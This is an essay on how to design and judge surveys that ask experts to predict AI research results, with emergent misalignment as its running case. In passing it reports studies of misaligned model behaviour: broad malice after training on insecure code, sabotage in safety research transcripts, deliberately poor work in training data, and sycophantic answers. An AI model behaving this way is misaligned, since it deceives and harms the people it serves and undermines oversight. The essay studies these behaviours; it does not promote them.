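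Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found almost no evidence that respondents who are told an experiment's hypothesis change their answers to fit it. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in five online surveys with over 12,000 respondents. In one experiment, respondents chose between news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, to test whether people prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Randomly chosen respondents first read either a hint about the hypothesis or a full statement of it. In one survey, different groups read opposite hypotheses. Neither the hints nor the full statements reliably made the results fit the hypothesis better.

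Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among Mechanical Turk workers, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using force against democracies and by 5 points in one about welfare, though the second increase was of borderline statistical significance. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus made no detectable difference.

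The studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues' main figures are shifts in the answers themselves. Mummolo and Peterson compared two versions of each experiment and asked whether the gap between them changed:

(treatment − control, knowing the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, not knowing it)

If knowing the hypothesis raises everyone's answers by five points in both versions of a study, the difference between the versions stays the same. De Quidt and colleagues examined a difference of this kind, the effect of pay on key pressing, and their mild messages gave a range of only 0.07 standard deviations for it. An advance survey usually reports a level, such as an average surprise rating, and has no second version to subtract, so the shifts in the answers themselves are the better guide for such a survey. The strength of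 the message also matters. Stating a hypothesis is more like the mild message than the blunt one, and de Quidt and colleagues describe Mummolo and Peterson's findings as in line with their own.

Gaurav Sood objects that many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents may not have been paying attention. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses the objection. Mummolo and Peterson's checks give it some support. Many respondents couldn't pick out the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it, and the Qualtrics respondents, who ignored the bonus, seemed less attentive than the Mechanical Turk workers. In de Quidt and colleagues' sample from a representative panel, about 65% failed an attention test, and those who passed responded more to the messages. But inattention can't be the whole explanation.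 On Mechanical Turk, opposite statements of the hypothesis raised correct guesses by 10 to 22 percentage points, and the results still didn't move towards the hypothesis respondents had read.

Other research mostly finds small effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 estimates from 52 studies and finds an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), though the estimates vary considerably. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an unscrupulous researcher could use strong messages to manufacture a false finding. In a laboratory and on two online platforms, the messages didn't eliminate or reverse any of four classic effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*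 detected no such effects among 2,254 people. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

### Do these findings apply to colleagues?

These studies probably understate how much a wish to help affects a survey of colleagues. Most of the participants were anonymous strangers answering on a web page, with nobody to disappoint. Mummolo and Peterson note that, in theory, demand effects are least likely in automated studies. A researcher answering a friend's survey reads it carefully, understands its purpose and will see the friend again. The blunt message may be the closer comparison, since anyone who answers a friend's survey is already doing the friend a favour.

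If opinions follow a bell curve and half the respondents would honestly call a result surprising, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations would raise that share to 55%, and a shift of 0.6 would raise it to 73%. These figures are gaps between people who read opposite messages, so the shift away from an honest answer is probably smaller. Half of 0.6 would raise the share to 62%. Researchers may also shift less than online workers do, because they care about accuracy and many have heard of demand effects. But nobody appears to have tested opposite messages on AI researchers who know the surveyor.

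The economics and political science experiments offer almost no guidance on what respondents infer from being asked. Participants deciding how much money to give a stranger learn nothing about the correct answer by discovering what the experimenter wants, because the experimenter doesn't already know the right amount. Respondents to a survey about a finished experiment do learn something about the result from being asked. The respondent in the Bayesian example went from 5% to 30% without wishing to please anyone, and the small effects in the economics and political science experiments give no reason to think that such a jump is unusual.

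### Making the invitation less informative

If a team asks for predictions before it runs the experiment, the invitation can't reveal a result, and the ratio in Bayes' rule falls towards 1. It may not reach 1, because respondents can still infer that the team thinks the experiment is promising or has seen something odd in a pilot. They also have to believe that the team has no result yet. Orne reports that students often distrusted even honest psychologists, and quotes one who said, "Psychologists always lie!" A dated public plan would help with this, but not with friends who know which result the team is hoping for.

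The emergent misalignment team couldn't have done this for its original finding, which it came across by accident. A team in that position can still ask about its next experiment, for example by describing the insecure-code result and asking what will happen when it trains a model on bad medical advice. But the answers would show only how well researchers predict the spread of a known effect.

A team that already has its result can also ask about other experiments that produced null results. In the Bayesian example, the ratio was 8 because the team surveyed colleagues after one in eight dull results. If it surveyed them after half of its dull results, the ratio would be 2, and a respondent who started at 5% would answer 9.5%. If it surveyed them after every dull result, the answer would stay at 5%. The emergent misalignment team had a suitable null result from its model trained on secure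 code.

Including experiments with dull results works only if respondents know that the team does this. They can learn it from the team's past surveys or from the invitation, but the invitation shouldn't say how many of the results were striking. If it says that one of the five was, respondents may start from a 20% chance for each, four times what they would otherwise have given for the insecure code experiment. Adding an obviously dull experiment with a null result also does little to hide which result was striking, and each extra experiment takes up more of the respondents' time.

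A third party could send the survey without naming the team. Respondents then couldn't use the team's reputation as a clue, and the team's friends wouldn't know whom they were helping. If the third party also kept respondents' names from the team, respondents would gain little by claiming foresight. Mummolo and Peterson cite an experiment by White and colleagues in which changing the apparent race and gender of the researcher made no difference to the results. But an alignment researcher can infer much more from a lab's name than those respondents could from a stranger's. In a small field, respondents may also recognise the team from the experiment itself. And if the third party handles only striking results, respondents could guess from its name that the result is striking.

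### Measuring what respondents guessed

A team can try to measure demand effects instead of preventing them. De Quidt and colleagues designed their messages for this purpose. A researcher randomly gives some people a message asking for higher answers and others a message asking for lower ones. If the messages have a stronger effect than whatever demand effect the study already has, the average without demand effects lies between the two groups' averages.

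An AI team could tell half its respondents that it expects high surprise ratings and the other half that it expects low ones. Suppose the real result averages 4.4 in the first group and 3.9 in the second, while the decoys stay below 3 in both. Respondents' wish to please the team would then have shifted the rating by only half a point, too little to explain why the real result stood out from the decoys.

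The method is less reliable for forecasts than for experiments on sharing money. It assumes that a message changes only what people think the researcher wants. De Quidt and colleagues acknowledge that the limits it estimates may fail if the message also changes the answer people would honestly give. The message "We expect high surprise ratings" also hints that something strange happened. Respondents who want to help would rate the real result as more surprising, while those who take the hint would expect something strange and find the result less surprising. The two reactions could cancel out, leaving similar averages in both groups and making it look as if respondents hadn't reacted.

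Most advance surveys are also too small for this. With 15 people in each group, the gap between the averages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 standard deviations, larger than the average effect of the blunt message. De Quidt and colleagues got similar estimates when people first did a task without a message and then repeated it with one. A small survey could therefore repeat a few questions at the end with a message attached and compare each person's two answers.

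At the end of the survey, the team can also ask respondents which result they think occurred and why they think the team ran the survey. Orne used such interviews but warned of a "pact of ignorance". Participants know that their answers may not count if they admit to having seen through the study, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose those answers, so both have a reason to avoid the subject. He advised starting with a very general question, pressing people who say they don't know to guess, and using an interviewer who doesn't know how the participant behaved.

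A correct guess is hard to interpret because the respondent may have picked up a clue from the survey or understood the experiment. Of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents who were given no information about the hypothesis, 33% identified it from a list of six or seven, about twice the rate of random guessing. Orne suggested describing a study to people who don't take part in it and asking them what they think the experimenter wants to prove. An AI team could adapt this by showing a few people the invitation and the list of outcomes, but not the description of the experiment. If they often pick the real result, the invitation or the list contains clues to it.

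Dropping everyone who guessed correctly would create a new bias, because some of them would have expected the result even without the clue of being asked. Suppose that, of 20 respondents, 6 expected the result from the description alone, 4 worked it out only because the team was asking, and 10 found it surprising. Without the clue, 14 respondents, or 70%, would have been surprised. If the team keeps everyone, it reports that 50% were surprised. If it drops the ten who guessed correctly, it reports 100%. Publishing both figures would at least show readers the range.

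## Measuring surprise and comparing it with ordinary forecasting error

An advance survey can ask respondents how surprising a result would be or how probable they think it is. The emergent misalignment team asked for surprise ratings, which are easy to give but impossible to check against the actual results. If respondents give probabilities, a reader can measure how wrong they were and compare that with how wrong researchers are about ordinary experiments.

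### Surprise ratings and probabilities

A surprise rating has no fixed unit, so two researchers may both rate "the model praises Hitler" 4 out of 5 even though one thinks it has a 20% chance and the other a 1% chance. The step from 2 to 3 may also be a smaller increase in surprise than the step from 4 to 5, but averaging the ratings counts the steps as equal. The scale also has a ceiling, so someone who rates a one-in-fifty outcome 5 can't rate a one-in-a-million outcome any higher.

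No result can prove a surprise rating wrong, so a respondent could rate everything on the list 5 and never make a mistake. Probabilities can be checked against results across many forecasts. When someone gives many different outcomes a 10% chance each, about 10% of them should happen, and if 40% do, the forecasts were too low. Forecasters call a good match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. It is hard to judge calibration from a single result, because events that a well-calibrated person gives a 5% chance still happen about one time in 20.

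Probabilities are harder to give than ratings, however. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed people on how AI tools affect their work and warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Estimating the chance of a single outcome is simpler than answering most of METR's questions, but a researcher who has never made forecasts may write 5% and mean only "no". Ratings also capture whether the respondent could explain the result if it happened, which probabilities do not. A surveyor with room for two questions could ask for both and publish the probabilities that respondents gave alongside ratings of 4 or 5.

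### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of error for a probability is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. For a single forecast it is

(p − y)²

where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Another measure, surprisal, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

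surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event with a 50% probability, such as a coin landing heads, has a surprisal of one bit, and each additional bit halves the probability.

| Probability given to the event | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Surprisal if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 4.3 bits |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.7 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 bit |

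In the earlier example, a respondent moved from 5% to 30% just because a team had sent a survey. At 5%, the event would carry 4.3 bits of surprise, slightly more than getting four heads in a row, while at 30% it would carry 1.7 bits, slightly less than getting two. Receiving the survey would therefore remove 2.6 of the 4.3 bits before the respondent had thought about the experiment.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a respondent believes the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

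(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what respondents report, so they do best by reporting exactly what they believe. A friend of the team who believes 30% but says 5%, to help the result look surprising, should expect a score of 0.27 instead of 0.21. This penalty is small and deters only people who care about their score, but exaggerating a surprise rating carries no penalty.

Surprisal and the Brier score differ most for extreme forecasts. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% and someone who gave it 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.9998, but their surprisals are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. Surprisal separates a researcher who thought a result unlikely from one who thought it nearly impossible. But a forecast of 0% has infinite surprisal if the event happens, so one careless respondent can make a group's average infinite. A surveyor can avoid this by making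 0.1% the lowest possible answer, which caps surprisal at about 10 bits.

Surprisal also rises when the surveyor divides the possibilities more finely. Subtracting the surprisal that the forecaster expected on average, given their stated probabilities, corrects for this. Someone who gives ten outcomes 10% each expects 3.3 bits and gets 3.3 bits whichever one occurs, so the excess is zero. Someone who gives misalignment 5% and its absence 95% expects only 0.3 bits. If the model turns out to be misaligned, they get 4.3 bits, an excess of 4 bits.

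### What an average hides

Suppose 20 researchers estimate the probability of a result that later occurs. Seventeen give it 2% and three give it 60%, so the median forecast is 2% and the mean is about 11%. A team could truthfully write that the median expert gave its result a 2% chance, and readers would assume that nobody expected it, even though three of the 20 thought it more likely than not.

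The mean forecast doesn't show these three either, since it would be the same if all 20 researchers had said 11%. The individual Brier scores would differ, though. In the divided group, 17 people score 0.96 and three score 0.16, whereas everyone in the unanimous group scores 0.79.

The three dissenters gave the result 30 times the probability that the others did, so the fact that it occurred is evidence that they understood something the others missed. They could also have been right by chance, because in a large enough group somebody will hold almost any opinion. The team can check how the three dissenters did on other questions. At a minimum, it can publish every forecast anonymously or state how many respondents gave the result more than 50%.

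### How often researchers mispredict experiments

Even perfectly calibrated researchers will sometimes be surprised by a result. Suppose they correctly give a 5% chance to one strange outcome in each of 100 fine-tuning experiments. About five of those outcomes will occur. The teams that observe them could each truthfully report that experts had thought the result very unlikely, but these reports would not be evidence that the field understands models poorly. Turner, Soligo and their colleagues inferred such poor understanding from the emergent misalignment survey. Supporting that inference would require showing that researchers' forecasts fail more often than their stated probabilities imply.

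The best-known data on ordinary forecasting error come from social science, where researchers have forecast whether published findings will hold up when another team repeats the experiment. In several projects they traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, and the final price served as the group's estimate of the probability of replication. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, covering 103 findings, of which about half replicated. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, the markets were right 73% of the time. The traders could read the original study and see how strong its evidence was, whereas respondents to an advance survey usually have no earlier version of the experiment to go on.

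Researchers did worse in a test closer to AI safety. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two research ideas had worked better. An idea might be a method for making a model reason more accurately or for getting round its safety training. The team took the ideas and their results from conference papers and counted the idea that did better on most of a paper's tests as the winner. They recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds of the specialists had published on their assigned topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each of 45 pairs, and the team discarded the few answers from people who had already read about both ideas.

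The majority of the five experts picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about what coin flips would achieve. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The best expert on each topic did better, and these five together got 60% right, but Wen and colleagues identified them using the same 45 pairs, so luck probably helped. They also found that math-heavy ideas that didn't work often misled the experts.

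On average, however, each expert agreed with the majority on their topic 75% of the time. Five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, since each person's vote counts towards it. The experts therefore did not share a confident mistaken view, and their low score seems to reflect a question on which the field had little common opinion. A report that most experts had wrongly predicted one of these results would be true but would mean very little.

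Experts' forecasts of AI safety experiments may be unreliable. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that a few researchers at one organisation often mispredicted the results of such experiments.

These error rates don't transfer directly to emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues' experts chose between two ideas that both had a serious chance of winning, while the respondents to the emergent misalignment survey judged outcomes that rarely occur. Someone who always predicts that nothing strange will happen is usually right about such outcomes but badly wrong about the exceptions, so forecasters can have a low overall error rate and still be very surprised by a few results.

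A team can get a more relevant rate by having the same respondents forecast several of its other experiments, which the previous section recommended as a way to make the invitation less revealing. If respondents have an average Brier score of 0.15 on six ordinary results and 0.80 on the striking one, they are competent forecasters and the striking result was unusual. If they average 0.40 on the ordinary results, they would have done better by answering 50% every time, so their error on the striking result is only weak evidence that it was unusual.

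### When both groups of experts were wrong

METR collected one of the clearest sets of expert forecasts in AI research for a trial of whether AI tools make programmers faster. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task, then compared how long the tasks took.

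While the trial was still running, 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning predicted its result.

| Who estimated | When | Change in task time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | During the trial | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts | During the trial | 38% shorter |
| The developers | Before each task | 24% shorter |
| The developers | After the trial | 20% shorter |
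| Measured result | | 19% longer |

The machine-learning experts expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take about 62 minutes with it, but it took about 119. Experts in both fields made almost the same error, whereas Wen and colleagues' experts disagreed with one another. The shared error may have come from earlier studies, most of which had found that AI tools made programmers faster. In two that Becker and colleagues cite, the gains were 21% and 56%.

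The survey avoided several of the problems described in earlier sections. METR gave the experts a detailed account of the developers, the projects and the method, and told them it didn't yet know the result, so they couldn't infer much about it from the invitation. The experts gave numerical forecasts, and Becker and colleagues published the average, quartiles and range for each group.

The survey's wording may still have raised the experts' forecasts somewhat. METR called the trial its "AI speedup study" in the document it gave them, and asked them to predict a "speedup factor". Those words suggest that AI would help, although METR's examples included a slowdown. But the wording seems unlikely to account for a gap of 57 percentage points, especially as the developers, who had used the tools themselves, also expected to be faster with them.

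The payment rule was also imperfect. METR offered most experts

max(0, $50 × (1 − (true answer − guess)²))

where the answer was the average time without AI divided by the average time with it. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always reward an honest answer, because the payment can't fall below zero. Take an expert who thinks there is an 80% chance that the ratio is 1.2 and a 20% chance that it is 3. The expert's average estimate is 1.56, which would earn $34.80 on average. A guess of 1.2 would earn $40, because the expert gets nothing in the unlikely case either way and may as well ignore it. The rule could have led experts to leave out extreme possibilities, but it gave nobody a reason to predict a speedup if they expected a slowdown.

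A more serious limitation is that each expert gave only a single best guess. An expert who predicted 38% might have given a slowdown a 25% chance or a 1% chance. The guess is enough to calculate how far the expert was from the result, but calculating a Brier score or a surprisal for the slowdown requires that probability.

As in the key-pressing experiment, the developers ranked cases much better than they predicted the overall level. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. AI also slowed them down less on tasks where they had expected more help from it, and not at all on those where they had expected the most.

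Some of the apparent forecasting error may come from imprecision in the experiment's result. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. If the true figure was 2%, the experts' error was still large, at about 40 percentage points instead of 57.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February. The returning developers' tasks took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers' tasks took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed people and tasks that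 AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the real benefit was larger than estimated.

The 2025 forecasts were still wrong, because they were about a particular trial with the tools of early 2025. But the same forecast for the second trial might not have been far off. The claim that experts overestimated AI tools is therefore true of a particular date, and repeating it a year later without the date may mislead readers about both the tools and the experts.

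### Forecasting misalignment from training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary error rate for emergent misalignment itself, though for computer forecasters rather than people. The forecasters predicted whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models, using 32 datasets in all, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour.

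They defined the event precisely. For each kind of misbehaviour, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, one of them misaligned. They put each question to the model 20 times before the fine-tuning and 20 times after it. They counted misalignment as having emerged only if two conditions held. A statistical test had to show that the model chose the misaligned answers more often after training, and the increase had to exceed

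τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ is the average change in the same model's answers after fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law, and σ is how much that change varied between the harmless datasets. Chen and colleagues set K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless training runs would wrongly count as misalignment. This threshold matters because many models' answers change a little after any training.

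Even so, the event can be small. Among the cases that counted, excluding those with harmless datasets, 15% involved an average increase of less than one percentage point. The behavior can also be mild, such as choosing a flattering answer from a list slightly more often. A forecaster can therefore predict the event correctly without predicting anything like the answers that made emergent misalignment famous, such as bringing up Hitler unprompted.

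Chen and colleagues trained their forecasting system on results from the 12 weaker models. They tested it on the five strongest models and nine datasets it had not been trained on, which gave 426 cases. Misalignment emerged in 95 of them, or 22%. A forecaster that always predicted no misalignment would be right 78% of the time, so the researchers relied on measures other than accuracy. One is AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where misalignment emerged than to one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

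| Forecaster | What it used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned | A description of the case and 100 training examples | 0.45 |
| 17 leading language models | The same | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Base rate | How often that kind of misbehaviour had emerged in earlier training runs | 0.71 |
| Three leading language models | The description, the examples and results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
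| Chen and colleagues' system | A reading of the dataset, the base rate and the model's original answers | 0.80 |

In this system, one language model describes any bad patterns in the dataset, and another rates how strongly those patterns push towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with the base rate and how often the model being trained chose misaligned answers beforehand. The system's average Brier score was 0.134 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, always answering 22% would score about 0.17, and using the base rate for each kind of misbehaviour scored 0.153. In a version of the test where misalignment emerged in exactly half the cases, the system was right 69.7% of the time.

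The base rate ignores the training data, yet it beat every leading model that had only the description and examples, because some kinds of misbehaviour emerge much more often than others. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given kind of misbehaviour, so it can't be used to identify which datasets are dangerous. It scores exactly 0.5 on that task, while the full system scores 0.79.

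These results suggest that misalignment after fine-tuning is partly predictable, but that even a system built to predict it makes many mistakes. Researchers who report surprise at a new case may therefore have predicted no worse than the best available method would have. However, Chen and colleagues did not test human forecasters, so their data don't show whether researchers would beat the base rate.

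The results also can't show whether anyone could have predicted emergent misalignment before its discovery, because Chen and colleagues built the system with the discovery in mind. One of its scores measures how broadly a dataset pushes a model towards misbehaviour, which they included because earlier research had traced emergent misalignment to a generally bad character. The system predicts where a known effect will appear, and the question it receives includes the kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't have to generate possible outcomes.

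### Can a language model replace the respondents?

A language model might seem an ideal respondent for an advance survey because it has no personal ties to the team, has no reputation to protect, and can't have heard about the result in casual conversation. A team can also ask it the same question hundreds of times in different words without its earlier answers carrying over. Wen and colleagues found that a model can outperform experts after suitable training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it consult summaries of older papers. It picked the winner in 64.4% of the pairs that the experts had judged, only seven more pairs than the experts' majority vote got right, but it got 77% right on the full set of 1,585.

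The training mattered more than the model's general ability. Without that training, leading models scored about 50% on the full set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly finds that small models trained on past results match or beat leading models on this kind of task, though some of the public leaderboard results it uses may contain errors. A team that asks an ordinary chatbot what result it would have expected will therefore get a poor forecast.

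Models are still somewhat prone to demand effects. Developers train them partly on people's approval, and the models can lean towards the answer a user seems to want. A model may also infer, as a person would, that someone who asks whether training on insecure code makes a model malicious has a reason for asking. Nobody seems to have measured how much these effects change models' forecasts of experiments.

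Wording and layout affect language models' answers. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair of ideas twice, reversing the order the second time, because language models often change their choice when the order changes. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would pass that test on only a quarter of pairs, so the untrained models' score of about 50% probably understates their ability to pick the winner. In a related task, Chen and colleagues had a model pick out bad training examples, including some in which the assistant deliberately did poor work. When they replaced a prompt that listed warning signs with a more neutral one, the share of those deliberately poor examples that the model caught rose from 2% to 9%.

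The most serious problem is that a model may have been trained on the published result. Its forecast would then have the same defect as a researcher's claim to have expected a result all along, because both would be made with the result already available. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in each test pair came from a paper published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and they limited the system's searches to papers from before that date. They also tested the system on 33 pairs involving ideas that had never appeared online, and it got 63.6% right. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

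*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) also reports that models beat experts, but on an easier task. Wen and colleagues explain that forecasters saw a real summary of a study and a copy with altered results, and had to identify the real one. A summary contains many clues besides the experiment's design, and even a small, older model scored above 80% after fine-tuning. Respondents to an advance survey have no finished text to check for consistency.

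In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the exact results were new, but emergent misalignment was already well known. Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the leading models without extra help, with an AUROC of only 0.65. Anthropic released it about a year after the original paper on emergent misalignment, so its training data presumably included discussions of the effect. Knowing that narrow training can have broad effects evidently doesn't make it easy to predict when it will.

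Nobody who follows AI safety can now predict the result of the insecure-code experiment without already knowing it, but a team could still put the question to a model that has no internet access and whose training data ended before February 2025. If the model predicted broad malice in response to an open, neutral question, that would suggest the published literature already contained clues to the result, though not that any researcher had put them together. A prediction of only worse code would be less informative, because models without special training are poor at forecasting experiments.

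## Assessing a published claim that experts were surprised

An abstract may state only that experts did not expect a result, with no other details about the survey. To check the claim, a reader has to find the survey and then ask why the team reported a survey at all.

### Tracing the claim back to the survey

1. Find the first-hand account. Look for the earliest detailed description by someone who ran the survey, because later papers may drop details and strengthen the wording, as they did with the emergent misalignment survey. If only another team describes the survey, the claim is hearsay.

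2. Identify the population. Find out how the team chose the people it asked, how many it asked and how many replied. If a paper says only "experts" or "researchers", it is safest to assume that the team asked people it knew.

3. Read the exact question. In 2023 TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, invited readers of an AI safety forum to predict findings about a neural network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. One item asked how likely the team was to conclude that retraining the network was a more promising way to change its behaviour than editing it. One reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of a number, and another asked what "more promising" meant. A wrong answer to that question might show only that the reader had misjudged the team.

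4. Work out what respondents could infer. Check who sent the survey, what the invitation said and whether the real result stood out on the list. TurnTrout asked readers not to treat the sharing of the work as a clue, and promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. The promise probably helped more than the request, since people find it hard to ignore what they know. One respondent mentioned having talked to the team about its results, which lets readers discount those answers.

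5. See how the team summarised the answers. Nobody can check the word "surprised" without figures. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* gives them. On average, researchers forecast a 75% chance that each of several cancer experiments would again produce a statistically significant result when another team repeated it. None of the five with reported results did. If the forecasts had been right and the experiments independent, that would happen about once in 1,000 times.

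6. Ask whether the team would have reported the survey if it had shown no surprise.

If the team has published its documents, a reader can often answer the first five questions from them. The last question is about surveys that readers never see.

### What happens when only surprise gets published

Suppose research teams run advance surveys on 100 results, 20 of which most of the field would have thought unlikely. The surveys correctly show surprise for 90% of those 20, which is 18. Because of friendly respondents, dull decoys and similar faults, they also wrongly show surprise for 30% of the other 80, which is 24. If teams publish only the surveys that show surprise, readers see 42 claims, of which 18 (about 43%) are right.

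The general formula is

share of claims that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of results that are truly unexpected, d is the share of those that surveys detect, and f is the share of other results for which surveys wrongly signal surprise. With d at 90%, the formula gives these figures:

| False signals (f) | If 20% of results are truly unexpected | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|
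| 10% | 69% of claims are right | 90% |
| 30% | 43% | 75% |
| 60% | 27% | 60% |

Publishing the other 58 surveys wouldn't change the 43%, because there would still be 42 claims of surprise and 24 would still be wrong. But it would change what readers could learn about the field. If only the surprising surveys appear, experts seem to be surprised every time. If all 100 appear, readers see that surveys signal surprise 42% of the time. A reader who can estimate the error rates can then work out how many results were truly unexpected:

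p = (share of surveys that signal surprise − f) / (d − f) = (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.20

Selective reporting most weakens general claims, such as the argument that failed predictions show AI researchers understand language models poorly. Evidence for such a claim must also include the surveys in which researchers weren't surprised.

Individual claims are also less reliable if a team can try more than once. The team might survey three groups of friends, or summarise the same answers in three ways, and report whichever version shows surprise. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one false signal in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Nearly all of the 20 unexpected results would produce a signal too, but only about 28% of the published claims would be right. The effect would be smaller for attempts that use the same answers,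 because they aren't independent.

If a team preregisters its questions, its respondents and its definition of surprise before anyone answers, it can't later choose the versions that give the most striking result. If it also promises to publish whatever the survey shows, readers will see the unsurprising results as well.

But preregistration doesn't fix a badly designed survey. A team could register a list of dull decoys, send it to ten friends and report the answers as planned. It could also try the questions on a few colleagues first and register the survey only if they seemed surprised, so the plan should mention any trial run.

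### Evidence that teams choose when to survey

No one seems to have counted the advance surveys that teams ran and then left out of their papers. The closest evidence comes from *Predicting Social Science Results*, in which the economists Daniel Evans, Toussaert and Imai present a preliminary review of 104 social science papers that include forecasts of their own results. Many of the research teams collected the forecasts after seeing their findings. The teams' main reason for collecting forecasts was to put their results in context, which could include showing that a result was surprising or new.

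The reviewers then checked whether timing was related to the results by comparing projects that researchers had preregistered before seeing either forecasts or results with all other projects. Across 834 measured outcomes, effects in the other projects were more concentrated around zero, a pattern that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. One possible explanation is that teams with null results seek forecasts to help get those results published. But projects with early preregistration may differ in other ways, for example by testing stronger treatments. Daniel Evans and colleagues also warn that many papers don't say when the team collected its forecasts, and that some preregistrations date from after the team had seen its results.

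A team commissions a survey when it expects the answers to make its result look more important, whether that result is null or striking. In AI safety, this habit would produce surveys about striking results.

Choosing which experiments to ask about based on their results can also make forecasters look worse than they are. In the review, average forecasts typically overestimated the difference between groups by about 0.12 standard deviations. Daniel Evans and colleagues suspect this is partly because teams ask about experiments that found no effect, while forecasters answer as if these were ordinary experiments. If AI teams survey colleagues only about bizarre results, even well-calibrated colleagues will seem to underestimate how strangely models behave.

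In a later talk with the same title, Daniel Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) list the "strategic incentives" of those who commission forecasts as a caveat. They also report that results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero. In social science, then, results often differ significantly from what experts expected.

Even an honest researcher can respond to this incentive. Chris Blattman, an economist at the University of Chicago, surveyed experts before a ten-year follow-up of a programme to reduce violence. He says in a testimonial on the Social Science Prediction Platform's website that the survey "really helped demonstrate the importance of the research findings". If the experts had predicted his findings correctly, the survey would have been much less useful for that purpose, and another researcher might have left it out to save space.

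A public register makes such omissions visible. When DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, asked people to predict what their own study of the platform would find, the public entry gave a study number, their names and a closing date, so anyone could have noticed if the study had never appeared. According to a post on the World Bank's development blog, the platform had reached 100 projects, and more than 50 articles and working papers used its forecasts. The gap between those figures isn't evidence of suppression, since DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for only 66 projects when they analysed the first 100. But a critic could look up the missing projects, which they couldn't do for a survey sent round by email. The Sloan Foundation (2025) has since given $500,000 to expand the platform, partly to show which findings are truly surprising.

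### The emergent misalignment survey, bias by bias

Owain Evans's February 2025 description is the first-hand account of the emergent misalignment survey. The table lists the ways the high surprise ratings he described could mislead. "Too high" means the bias would make the result look more surprising than it was to the field.

| Possible bias | Effect on reported surprise | Is its size known? | What would settle it |
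|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues share the team's assumptions | Too high | No | How the team chose respondents |
| Respondents worry more about AI, or know more about it, than most researchers | Too low | No | Respondents' fields of work |
| Some respondents had heard about the result | Too low | No, though Evans says they didn't know it | Their answers to a question about this |
| The description hinted at the result or omitted details | Either | No | The text that respondents read |
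| The decoys were dull | Too high | No | The full list, with average ratings |
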